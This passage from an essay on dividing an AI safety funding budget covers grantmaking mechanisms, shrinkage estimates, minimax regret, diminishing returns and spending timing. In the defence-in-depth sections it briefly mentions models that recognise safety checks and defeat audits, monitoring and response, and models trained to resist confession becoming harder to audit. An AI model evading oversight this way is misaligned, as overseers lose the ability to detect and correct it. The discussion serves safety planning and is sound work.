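A funder who followed the averages would pay for the testing and the interpretability tool. Under the S-process, the technical recommender pays for the tool and the policy recommender pays for the draft, so the testing gets nothing although both like it. According to the Fund's announcement, the results did favour projects that at least one recommender was excited about over those that everyone agreed on. This gives unusual ideas a chance of being funded, but it makes each grant depend heavily on one person's judgment.

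That person may not have had long to form their judgment. thezvi (2025), a recommender in three rounds, admits in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* to being unable to investigate every promising application seriously, even after working well beyond the required hours.

### What Lightcone Commons changed

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a platform that opens a version of the S-process to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, with recommendations due around 23 October and further rounds every three months.

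The main changes concern the experts, whom the platform calls evaluators. They can stick to subjects they know and don't have to look at every application or attend meetings. Applicants no longer need a speculation grant (an early grant from someone with a delegated budget) to compete on equal terms. Habryka also dropped themed rounds and special treatment for matching pledges, in which a funder promises to match other people's donations. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* shows that the older fund kept both.

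Funders who like the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. For example, if a funder with $3 million wants a project to receive up to $100,000 and a funder with $1 million wants it to receive up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 three to one and the smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000, so each contributes $75,000. A funder could still hide its enthusiasm and let others pay. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thezvi, an evaluator in the first round, accepts that people can game the system to some extent but thinks it would be obvious if they did.

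Letting evaluators specialise should produce better-informed estimates, but it makes comparisons between fields harder. Someone who reads only interpretability proposals can't say whether the best of them is a better use of money than a draft agreement. The funder still has to make that comparison when deciding how much money each evaluator will direct, so the problem of dividing money between fields remains. Evaluators also receive 2% of the money that follows their recommendations, or $100,000 on $5 million, which may reward them for sounding confident as well as for being right.

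### The optimizer's curse

If funders back each expert's favourite project, they will tend to back the projects that each expert overestimates most. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Even if an expert's estimates are unbiased as a group, the highest one is probably too high.

Suppose three proposals would each actually buy 0.1 basis points. The funder's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, so the estimates are right on average. But the highest of the three will be 0.15 unless all three come out low, which happens one time in eight. If the funder picks the proposal with the highest estimate, that estimate averages 7/8 × 0.15 + 1/8 × 0.05 = 0.1375, and the funder gets 27% less than expected. With ten proposals, the highest estimate would almost always be 0.15.

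When some estimates are noisier than others, the curse can also lead the funder to the wrong project. The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what the funder would have expected from a typical grant before studying this one:

adjusted estimate = prior + weight × (estimate − prior)

The weight is the variance of true values among such grants, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimate's error. If the typical error is as large as the typical difference between grants, the weight is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If the error is three times as large, the weight is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

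If the prior is 0.05 basis points, a testing team with a good record and an estimate of 0.15 might get a weight of 0.5, for an adjusted estimate of 0.1. An applicant with an untested idea and an estimate of 0.5 might get a weight of 0.1, for an adjusted estimate of 0.095. The testing team's adjusted estimate is slightly higher, although its original estimate was less than a third of the applicant's.

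Shrinkage also helps with the 2025 survey, where both the highest and the lowest scores came from areas with few raters. Only two areas received a perfect 5 for importance, and each had three raters, as did each of the three lowest-ranked areas. The five areas with at least 14 raters all finished between 6th and 25th. One simple correction is to add five imaginary raters to every area, each giving roughly the average score across all ranked areas, which is 3.8 for importance and 3.5 for tractability. Forecasting emerging abilities, the survey's winner, then falls from 21.3 to 16.3. Oversight of agents and the search for hidden capabilities, which had 9 and 16 raters, take the lead with about 17.3 each. The case for funding agent oversight therefore remains strong after the correction, but the case for funding forecasting is weaker.

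The difficulty is choosing the prior. For the three hypothetical grants, one option is a sceptical 0.05 basis points per $10 million. Another is 0.37, based on Sempere's median of about $27 million per basis point for past AI safety research. The table shows results for both priors, with illustrative weights. International agreements get the lowest weight because the estimated chance of adoption alone has a thirtyfold range.

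| Grant | Original estimate | Weight | Adjusted, prior of 0.05 | Adjusted, prior of 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.070 | 0.262 |
| International agreements | 0.135 | 0.3 | 0.076 | 0.300 |
| Deployment safety | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.090 | 0.282 |

With the sceptical prior, deployment safety stays first, but its lead over interpretability falls from 0.05 to 0.02 basis points. With the optimistic prior, all three estimates rise and international agreements come first, because their estimate is the least certain and so moves furthest towards the prior. The sceptical prior is probably safer, since Sempere's figure describes past work rather than the next grant. But a funder who can't rule out the optimistic prior has little reason to give the whole $100 million to whichever grant ranks first.

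## Dividing the budget when the point of failure is unknown

Ranking the three kinds of work isn't enough to decide how to divide $100 million among them. That sum is ten times the size of the grants in the earlier estimates, so returns may fall long before the money runs out. Nobody knows which kind of failure the money will have to prevent, either. Two invented examples deal with these problems separately.

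### One budget and three worlds

In the first example, the serious failure will start inside the model (world A), come from competition and spread (world B), or come from misuse and accidents in use (world C). The funder must commit the money before finding out which world it is in. The table shows how many basis points of risk $100 million spent on each kind of work would remove in each world. The values are larger than the earlier estimates to keep the arithmetic simple. The example also assumes that each dollar spent on a kind of work removes as much risk as the one before.

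| Whole budget spent on | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| International agreements | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Deployment safety | 1 | 2 | 10 |

If the funder gives the worlds probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, interpretability has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.7 basis points. Agreements come to 4.2 and deployment safety to 3.1. Other probabilities give other winners:

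| Probability of A, B and C | Interpretability | International agreements | Deployment safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 3.9 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| 22%, 36%, 42% | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The last row, which uses the illustrative weights from the failure map, reverses the original order. Moving only nine percentage points from world A to world B is enough to eliminate interpretability's lead over agreements, and experts disagree about these probabilities by much more than that.

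### The price of an even split

Regret measures how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the world that occurs. If a funder spends everything on interpretability and world B occurs, it removes 1 basis point when it could have removed 10, so its regret is 9 basis points.

| Choice | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
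| All interpretability | 0 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 5.7 |
| All agreements | 8 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 4.2 |
| All deployment safety | 9 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 3.1 |
| Even split | 5.67 | 5.67 | 5.67 | 5.67 | 4.33 |

The even split removes (10 + 2 + 1) ÷ 3 = 4.33 basis points in every world. Any other split removes less in at least one world, because each kind of work, and therefore any mixture of them, removes 13 basis points in total across the three worlds. The even split therefore minimizes the largest regret, which makes it the "minimax regret" choice. Compared with spending everything on interpretability, it cuts the largest regret from 9 to 5.67 basis points and lowers the expected value by 5.7 − 4.33 = 1.37 basis points.

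Moving $10 million from interpretability to agreements lowers the largest regret to 8.1 and gives up only 0.15 basis points. Going from there to the even split gives up half a basis point for each further point it takes off the largest regret.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners of flood defences and energy systems like this method. It needs no probabilities, and a public body that follows a fixed procedure is harder to accuse of favouritism. It also avoids a problem with preparing only for the worst outcome. Suppose there were a fourth world in which interpretability removed 0.1 basis points and nothing else helped. A funder who looked only at the worst outcome would put everything into interpretability to gain that 0.1. The fourth world wouldn't affect a funder who was minimising the largest regret, because regret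 there could be at most 0.1.

A funder who trusts its probabilities and cares only about reducing risk should not give up the 1.37. Vague probabilities don't change this on their own. If the chance of world A could be anything from 30% to 70% but averages 50%, interpretability is still worth 5.7, provided the ratio between the chances of the other two worlds stays the same.

The even split is easier to justify when the funder has no average it can defend, perhaps because its advisers disagree and it has no reason to trust one more than another. If the probabilities of worlds B and C stay in the same ratio, the even split does better than interpretability once the probability of world A falls below about 34%. A funder who can't say why 50% is a better estimate than 30% therefore doesn't know that the even split would do worse.

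The loss from splitting evenly may also be worth accepting when several parties share the budget. If three donors are each certain of a different world, one expects 10 basis points from the interpretability plan and the others expect 1 and 2. Each expects 4.33 from the even split, so it is much more likely to keep all three contributing.

Minimax regret has weaknesses of its own. Anderson and Zachary show that the answer depends heavily on which scenarios the planner lists. If the funder left out world C as too unlikely, the method would give 47% of the money to interpretability, 53% to agreements and nothing to deployment safety, which received a third when world C was included. Listing many more scenarios doesn't necessarily help. When a planner has n amounts to choose, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. Dividing a fixed budget three ways leaves only two amounts to choose, because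 the third is whatever remains, so even if the funder listed fifty worlds, at most three would determine the split.

Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change the result. Suppose the funder will either give everything to one applicant or split the money evenly among the original three. A fourth applicant then claims that it could remove 16 basis points in world C and none elsewhere. The even split's largest regret rises to 11.67, while deployment safety's stays at 9 and the fourth applicant's is 10. The funder would now switch from the even split to giving everything to deployment safety. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms could exploit this, so a funder should check such claims before adding them to the table.

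*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies the method to a related problem. In its model, a regulator decides how an AI company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, without knowing which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. In ten of them, safety work doesn't also make models more capable. In those ten, the best fixed division kept the risk of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could have achieved with the same options. Not knowing whether safety work also advances capabilities added much more risk, up to 5.9 points in one version with the main budget.

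These figures come from a stylised scenario, but they suggest that a funder should find out whether its own uncertainties change the ranking of divisions before it gives up expected value to guard against them. Most of the unknowns in Gan's model hardly changed which division was best, so not knowing them added little regret. Worlds A, B and C are an extreme case because each has a different best division. A division with low regret can also still leave a high risk of catastrophe. Even with safety research fully understood, the best fixed division at Gan's main budget left a 58% chance of catastrophe, compared with the 75% that the scenario assumed at full speed.

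### Diminishing returns

The even split looks worse on average partly because the first example assumes that a third of the money buys a third of the benefit. If a third of the money bought half the benefit, the even split would remove 6.5 basis points in every world, which is more than the 5.7 expected from interpretability alone. Spreading the money is better, even for a funder who doesn't care about regret, if a third of it buys more than about 44% of the benefit.

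The second example therefore sets the three worlds aside and gives each kind of work a single value that falls as spending rises. The funder wants to make this total as large as possible:

total = sum of v × ln(1 + x ÷ k)

Here x is what the funder spends on a kind of work, k is what everybody else spends on it over the same period, v sets how valuable the work is, and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the total spending on a kind of work adds 0.69 × v basis points, so the same gain requires more money in a larger field. All the inputs are invented.

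| Kind of work | Others' spending (k) | Value (v) | Basis points from doubling the field | Basis points from the first $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $100 million | 3 | 2.1 | 0.030 |
| International agreements | $40 million | 2 | 1.4 | 0.050 |
| Deployment safety | $260 million | 5 | 3.5 | 0.019 |

Deployment safety has the highest v, but its first $1 million buys the least because so much money is already there.

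The best division gives every field that receives money the same marginal value, meaning the amount of risk that an additional dollar would remove. If the last $1 million spent on agreements removes less risk than another $1 million for interpretability would, moving that $1 million reduces the total risk at no extra cost, so the original division can't have been the best one. A field that receives nothing must have a marginal value no higher than that of the funded fields.

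The marginal value of a field is the derivative of its term in the total, v ÷ (k + x). Setting it equal to a common value, λ, gives

x = v ÷ λ − k

and adding this up over the funded fields gives

λ = (sum of their v) ÷ (budget + sum of their k)

Splitting $100 million between interpretability and agreements gives λ = (3 + 2) ÷ (100 + 100 + 40) = 0.0208 basis points per $1 million. Interpretability then gets 3 ÷ 0.0208 − 100 = $44 million and agreements get 2 ÷ 0.0208 − 40 = $56 million. Deployment safety gets nothing because its first $1 million would buy only 0.0192 basis points, which is less than λ.

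If v for deployment safety is 6 instead of 5, its first $1 million buys 0.0231 basis points, which is enough for the field to receive money. Applying the same formula to all three fields then gives $36.4 million to interpretability, $50.9 million to agreements and $12.7 million to deployment safety.

The size of the budget also determines how many fields to fund. With the original values:

| Budget | Interpretability | International agreements | Deployment safety |
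|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0 | $10 million | $0 |
| $50 million | $14 million | $36 million | $0 |
| $100 million | $44 million | $56 million | $0 |
| $200 million | $80 million | $80 million | $40 million |
| $1 billion | $320 million | $240 million | $440 million |

Agreements receive about the first $27 million. Interpretability starts to receive money after that, and deployment safety does at $120 million. For a very large funder, what others spend hardly matters, and the shares move towards the ratio of the three values, 3 to 2 to 5. Gan's model has a similar pattern. In one version, the best fixed division takes all the extra safety computing power from customers when it is allowed to reduce their service only a little, and starts to cut capability research as well when it is allowed to reduce service more.

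A funder doesn't need to find the exact optimum. The division into $44 million and $56 million removes 2.84 basis points, and an even split removes 2.68, which is 6% less. If v for deployment safety were really 6 and the funder kept the original division, it would lose about 0.014 basis points, or half a percent. Putting everything into one field is riskier. Spending the whole budget on agreements would remove 2.51 basis points, but spending it all on deployment safety would remove only 1.63.

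Funders can calculate v by dividing their estimate for the first $10 million by ln(1 + 10 ÷ k). The earlier estimates of 0.1, 0.135 and 0.15 basis points give values of about 1.05, 0.6 and 4. With the same figures for others' spending, the best division of $100 million becomes $0 for interpretability, $13 million for agreements and $87 million for deployment safety.

The same formula has now given nearly opposite results, so a funder should doubt the formula as well as the inputs. The logarithm implies that adding $87 million to a field that already has $260 million reduces the marginal value of funding by only a quarter. If only two or three good testing teams have room to grow, returns will fall much faster. Returns may also rise at first. The $12.7 million in the earlier variant might not cover the start-up costs of a secure test facility, in which case the funder should give deployment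 safety either more or nothing.

### Layers of defence

Both examples add up the benefits of separate kinds of work. When a threat has to get past several defences in turn, their failure rates multiply. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows enough people to survive and recover. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

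p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience. Halving any of the three halves p.

Suppose audits miss 40% of hidden aims, monitoring misses 20% of the harmful actions that follow, and responders fail to contain 50% of the actions that monitoring misses. If these failures are independent, 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4% of hidden aims cause serious harm. Halving any one of the rates lowers this to 2%. Cutting a rate by ten percentage points helps most in monitoring, where it lowers the 4% to 2%, compared with 3% for audits and 3.2% for response.

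The best investment might be the layer of defence that already works best. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise funders to ask which layer's failure rate they can halve the most times for their money. A layer that almost always fails is usually a poor target. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, little could stop the damage from becoming global, so it makes more sense to spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. Containing a dangerous AI model after its weights are public may be just as hard.

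They conclude that a large enough budget should cover all three layers, because the cheap improvements in each one run out. None of the three AI proposals does much for resilience, so a funder who splits the money evenly among them still largely neglects that layer.

The formula p = c × g × e doesn't require the layers to be independent, because each probability already assumes that the earlier layers have failed. But it is a mistake to multiply failure rates that were measured separately. Suppose audits, monitoring and response have separate failure rates of 40%, 20% and 50%, and that in 5% of cases the model recognises every check and defeats all three. The share of hidden aims that cause serious harm is then 7.6%, rather than the 4% given by multiplying the separate rates. Halving monitoring's other failures would reduce that share to 6.3%, while halving the number of cases in which the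 model defeats all three would reduce it to 5.2%.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme case. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and 10% if they always coincide. Dung and Mai then examined seven safety techniques to see which of seven conditions could defeat each one. Three inexpensive methods, which train a model on feedback from people, from other models or from a weaker supervisor, share almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques would be vulnerable if models generalised from their safety training in dangerous ways.

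The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It includes one method based on a model's internals, which adjusts the patterns that represent concepts such as honesty. That method's weaknesses differed from those of the other techniques, which is a reason to fund some interpretability even if it is unreliable. However, the comparison leaves out safety evaluations and monitoring, so it can't show whether interpretability and red-teaming fail together. The *AuditBench* results suggest that they sometimes do, since the strongest training against confession made models harder to audit with either method.

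A weak tool can be more useful than a strong one if its failures overlap less with those of the tools already in use. Suppose a test misses 20 of every 100 dangerous models. A second, similar test also misses 20, but 18 of them are the same, so using both still leaves 18 undetected. Replacing the second test with a probe that catches only 30% of dangerous models, independently of the first test, would leave 14.

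### Work that depends on other work

A strong layer of protection reduces the need for the next one, but some kinds of work make each other more valuable. For example, an agreement that requires developers to pass a safety test achieves little if the test doesn't work, and a good test achieves less if the most reckless developer can skip it.

Suppose such an agreement has a 15% chance of coming into force, the test has a 40% chance of working, and the two together would remove 50 basis points of risk. The expected reduction in risk is 0.15 × 0.4 × 50 = 3 basis points. Raising the test's chance of working to 50% adds 0.75 basis points. If the agreement were twice as likely, the same improvement to the test would add 1.5.

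A funder doesn't always need to pay for both. A grant that raised the chance of the agreement from 15% to 17% would add 0.4 basis points on its own. Together with the better test, it would add 1.25 basis points, only 0.1 more than the total if each were funded alone. This extra gain becomes important when one of the factors starts close to zero, such as when no usable test exists yet.

Technical work could support international agreements in several ways. Better capability tests might let negotiators relax computing limits, like those in MIRI's draft, for models shown to lack dangerous abilities. Red teams could try to cheat a proposed test before governments write it into a treaty, and interpretability researchers could look for signs that a model passed only because it recognised the test. Monitoring would supply the cases that governments report through an incident channel.

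Agreements can also make technical results easier to adopt. The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses in Dung and Mai's table both have a high "safety tax", meaning that they add expense or reduce performance. One of them, Scientist AI, would answer questions and explain observations without pursuing goals. Private companies are unlikely to accept a less capable system while their rivals don't, which is why Dung and Mai consider political action central. In the earlier interpretability estimate, an agreement that raised the chance of adoption from 50% to 80% would increase the grant's value from 0.1 to 0.16 basis points.

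A funder can allow for these links by scoring combinations of grants as well as individual grants. For example, it could compare spending $10 million on a test with spending $5 million on the test and $5 million on negotiators who want to use it.

### The case for spreading

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains why the foundation divides its money among causes as different as farm animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Its main reason is that people with different values may have no common scale for comparing these causes. That reason applies less to AI safety, where all three kinds of work are meant to prevent the same catastrophes. It could still matter to a board that can't agree whether to count every accident that kills 100 people or only threats of extinction.

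Coefficient Giving's practical reasons apply more directly. A foundation that already has staff who know a field can expand there quickly when the evidence changes, and can use what it learns in one field to improve its grants in another.

Diminishing returns are the strongest of these reasons. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives an example with ten options, one of them five times as good as each of the others, in which spending ten times as much on an option achieves only twice as much good. Putting everything into the best option yields 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while an even split yields 5 + 9 = 14. Funding only the best option does more good only if that option is more than nine times as good as each of the others. With three options and the same rate of decline, it would have to be about five times as good. The highest of the earlier estimates for the three AI grants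 was only 1.5 times the lowest. But Karnofsky's rate of decline was a rough intuition about giving well over tens of millions of dollars a year to one cause, and returns may not diminish as quickly for a funder with $50 million a year.

Robust decision making offers a different argument for spreading the budget. Lempert's *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) describes it as testing strategies against a very large number of possible futures instead of predicting one. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), analysts use it for problems such as water supply and coastal flooding, where people don't know or can't agree on the probabilities or the effects of an action.

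The funder in the first example can do this on a small scale. Suppose the funder considers every possible combination of probabilities for the three worlds, gives the combinations equal weight, and wants an expected reduction of at least 3 basis points. The even split meets this target in all of the combinations, and interpretability meets it in 68%. Interpretability always misses the target when world A has a probability below 12.5%, and always meets it when the probability is above about 22%. The funder can then concentrate on whether world A could really be that unlikely.

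But the result depends on the target. If the funder wants 5 basis points, the even split never achieves it, while interpretability does in 35% of the combinations. A funder also can't yet test its budget against a standard set of AI futures. Most AI scenarios so far have been more illustrative than comprehensive, as *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* points out.

### The case for concentrating

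The advice to spread a budget applies mainly to large funders. Coefficient Giving thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on a single area, and Karnofsky didn't recommend diversification to someone giving even $100,000 a year. In the second example, any budget below about $27 million should go entirely to agreements, because the money runs out before the marginal value of agreements falls to that of interpretability.

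This works only if small donors pay attention to one another. If ten donors with $10 million each looked at the same figures and all chose agreements, together they would remove 2.51 basis points, while the best division would remove 2.84. Later donors should count earlier donors' grants as part of others' spending, which would lead some of them to choose interpretability.

The need for expertise is another reason to concentrate the budget. Karnofsky found a huge benefit in having one person work full-time on each cause, with some help from colleagues. Three specialists at $300,000 a year each would cost $1.8 million over two years, which is less than 2% of a $100 million budget but 18% of a $10 million one.

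The philosophical argument for concentrating the budget is that philanthropists should be neutral about risk. Investors diversify because losing everything would ruin them, but Karnofsky argues that a foundation whose grants achieve nothing suffers no equivalent of bankruptcy. In *Most donors get risk wrong*, a donation adviser makes the related complaint that donors keep their AI wealth at enormous risk but are often extremely cautious about giving it away.

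The risk of catastrophe gives the funder no extra reason to split the budget evenly, because the basis points already measure that risk. If the funder's probabilities in the first example are right and the catastrophe is extinction, giving up 1.37 basis points of risk reduction means about 1.1 million more expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. The even split lowers the chance that the funder will have backed the wrong work, but raises the chance of catastrophe. Only doubt about the probabilities, or diminishing returns, can justify that.

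Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* applies risk neutrality to individual grants. The foundation thinks that a few large successes account for much of the good philanthropy does, and that other funders neglect ideas that seem strange or uncertain. One of its examples is David Baker's protein design lab, which it began to support on a large scale in 2017, when machine learning methods in the field were still unproven. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

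Coefficient Giving also reports failures. Its gene-drive grants have advanced the science but haven't yet saved anyone from malaria, and most of the pandemic funding that its grantees campaigned for never arrived. It suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which is a reason to prefer the safer of two grants with the same estimated expected value. Among the three AI proposals, that would favour the testing team, which has a 40% chance of success, compared with 2% for each of the others.

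A funder can practise hits-based giving in several fields at once. Ten independent projects that each have a 10% chance of success have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, while a single project ten times the size may still have only a 10% chance. Coefficient Giving's successes came from protein design, housing reform and farm animal welfare. The organization warns against making every grant a compromise, because consensus tends to filter out unusual ideas. A funder who gives $44 million to interpretability and $56 million to agreements can still back the most ambitious credible project in each field, even if half of its advisers would have rejected it.

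## Deciding when to spend and when to buy information

A funder who has divided $100 million between fields must still decide how much of it to spend now. Some of the work takes weeks and some takes a decade, and nobody knows when AI systems will become capable enough to cause the worst failures.

### Lead times

| Work | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Finding a weakness in a developer's monitoring | About three weeks, in METR's exercises |
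| Making chips that let inspectors check how people use them | Two to five years, plus one or two to fit them |
| Reading a model's aims reliably | Five to ten years from 2025, on Amodei's estimate |
| Negotiating a major arms treaty | Nine years for START |

Suppose a short forecast puts very capable systems at the end of 2028 and a long one at the end of 2036. The long forecast isn't especially cautious, since Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. On the short forecast, only the work in the first row is likely to finish in time. On the long one, the chips should also be ready, and the other two might be.

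A project that needs exactly five years is worth nothing if it gets only two, unless somebody can use the half-finished result. But most projects have no fixed length, so a funder can ask how likely each one is to be in place when it is needed. The values below are invented and refer to a $10 million grant made today.

| Kind of work | Basis points if in place | Chance by 2028 | Value, short forecast | Chance in 2036 | Value, long forecast |
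|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.25 | 10% | 0.025 | 70% | 0.175 |
| International agreements | 0.30 | 15% | 0.045 | 50% | 0.150 |
| Deployment safety | 0.15 | 80% | 0.120 | 30% | 0.045 |

The three options rank in opposite orders under the two forecasts. Deployment safety does badly under the long forecast because new models make old tests and repairs obsolete, so little of what the grant buys today would still protect anyone in 2036. Interpretability has the highest expected value if the funder thinks the short forecast is less than about 56% likely. Deployment safety has the highest above about 58%, and agreements lead narrowly in between.

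The 0.045 figure is a reason to delay buying tests, rather than to give them up. If $10 million earns 5% a year above inflation, it will grow to $14.8 million in eight years, which can pay for tests of the models that exist then. Interpretability research has to start sooner, because a five-year project must begin by the end of 2031 to be ready for 2036.

The same comparison helps with risks for which there is little evidence so far. A funder can defer spending on a risk if a warning is likely to come early enough to prepare a response. A year's warning is plenty of time to develop a new set of tests, but far too little to negotiate a treaty.

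An agreement to slow AI down would lengthen every deadline in the table. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes a September essay in which Amodei argues that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If two more years raised interpretability's chance of being ready from 10% to 30%, this grant would gain 0.05 basis points, and other technical projects would benefit too.

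### Early work and late work

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), considers five effects that make work more valuable at one time than another:

- **Nearsightedness.** People see distant risks poorly, so work done closer to the danger is better aimed.
- **Course setting.** It is easier to choose a good direction for a field than to turn a large field around.
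- **Self-improvement.** Someone who learns a skill early can use it for longer.
- **Growth.** Early recruits have time to train others.
- **Serial depth.** Some steps can't begin until others are finished, so hiring more people later doesn't make up for lost years.

Of the considerations Ord weighed, only nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will be useful, favours waiting. He concluded that people should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, which ended in 2024.

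The case for growth is weaker when time is short. Suppose a $10 million training programme produces nothing for three years and then research worth $4 million a year. Over ten years it produces $28 million of research, but over two years it produces none. It takes five and a half years to match the research that the $10 million could have funded directly. A funder who expects to have only two years should therefore hire people who can already do the work.

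### How fast to spend

A mathematical model from 2022 tries to find the best rate of spending. It treats all AI safety donors as one funder, who each year spends some capital on research, some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest:

change in capital = return on investments − research spending − influence spending

Money spent in a hurry buys less. With the model's default values, doubling a year's research spending produces only 2^0.3 = 1.23 times as much research, and doubling influence spending produces 1.15 times as much influence. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, S, and the chance that advanced AI goes well is an S-shaped function of it:

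chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

Here S₀ is the preparedness needed for a 50% chance of success, and l sets how quickly that chance rises near S₀. The model weights the chance of success in each year by the probability that advanced AI arrives that year, and searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

If safety was hard, the best schedule was to spend about 35% of capital a year during the 2020s with a median forecast of 2030 for advanced AI, and about 5% with a median of 2050. The S-shaped curve starts flat, so when the problem is hard and there is time, the funder does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part. In nearly every version of the model, the best schedule was to spend more than funders actually did in 2022, which the model-builders estimated at no more than 3% of capital a year. But the best schedule was usually only 5–15% better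 than spending just the investment returns.

An economist who reviewed the model thought it was broadly on the right track for a funder who controlled the whole field's budget. A funder who controls only part of it has to allow for how other funders will respond, which makes the problem much harder. He also found that the value of money kept for a last-minute emergency depended on whether the model counted in dollars or millions of dollars, which can't be right. The model-builders replied that this shouldn't affect their main results. They thought the model's biggest weakness was that it mostly ignored research that other people would do anyway.

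Another reader suspected that spending so much faster would do harm, for example by giving the field a reputation for extravagance. The model can't represent this harm because extra spending in the model always helps a little. Its percentages also depend on around 40 inputs, so they are a poor guide to this year's budget. The general conclusion that spending should be faster is more believable, since money left over after the danger has passed reduces no risk.

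### Safety research before the danger

Gan's model of computing power covers a much shorter period, from when AI can do a programmer's job to when it outperforms the top human experts. In the model, this takes 18 months at full speed. Forecasts that Gan cites put the median length between 9 and 18 months, so a two-year grant made at the start of the period could outlast it.

One company starts by giving 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator wants to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have had during the period, and no new level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

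Gan compares taking additional computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of progress unchanged, while taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time but delays the better services that customers would get at the end of the period. Taking it from customers is the smaller loss if they would receive more than 63.5% of the computing power after the period ends. If they would receive less, taking it from capability research is.

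The answer also depends on how much a company already spends on capabilities. If capability research uses more than 64% of the company's computing power, the answer changes in favour of cutting that research, whatever customers would receive later. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that figure includes serving free users and some safety work.

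The result that matters most for timing is that safety research should come early. In the model, the risk at any moment is

risk = danger from current capabilities × e^(−K)

where K is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to K halves all later risk, but can do nothing about risk already taken. At full speed the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Knowledge that halved the risk from the beginning would lower this to 50%, while the same knowledge acquired after half of the accumulated risk had passed would lower it only to 65%.

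| How the company schedules safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% of computing power throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for the first 30% of the progress in capability, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages, starting above a third and falling to 5% | 51.0% |

The last three schedules cost customers the same amount, but moving the research earlier lowers the risk by almost seven percentage points. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the twelve-stage schedule lowers it to 14%.

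These percentages come from risk judgments in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan does not present them as estimates. The advice to start early could also fail if safety research became much more productive as AI improved. Shifting safety's share of computing power later relative to customers' could make sense only if productivity grew by more than 5.5% a month, or nearly doubled every year. That assumption may seem less extreme now that AI systems do some of the research.

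### What information is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to become if something is learned before it is made. In the example with three failure worlds and probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the best choice without further information is interpretability, which removes 5.7 basis points on average. A funder who knew the true world could always choose the work that removes 10:

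value of perfect information = (0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10) − 5.7 = 4.3 basis points

Since returns in that example are constant, the funder would need about 75% more money to gain as much without the information, so perfect information is worth about as much to it as an extra $75 million. If the funder has to buy the information out of its original $100 million, it should pay at most $43 million, because the remaining $57 million would then remove 5.7 basis points, the same as the full $100 million would without the information.

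Real studies are imperfect. Suppose one identifies the true world 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time. A funder who follows the result will remove

0.7 × 10 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 = 7.45 basis points

on average, whichever world is true. The study is worth 7.45 − 5.7 = 1.75 basis points, and the funder could pay up to about $23 million for it out of the budget. A study that was right only 40% of the time would be worth nothing. It would do better than a random guess, but the funder would still choose interpretability after every possible result.

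Waiting for the result also takes time away from the work. If the study takes six months, the funder has two years, and nothing starts until the result arrives, a quarter of the work is lost. The funder then removes 0.75 × 7.45 = 5.59 basis points, which is slightly worse than ignoring the study, even if the study is free. With ten years available, only a twentieth of the work is lost to the same delay, and the funder removes 7.08 basis points.

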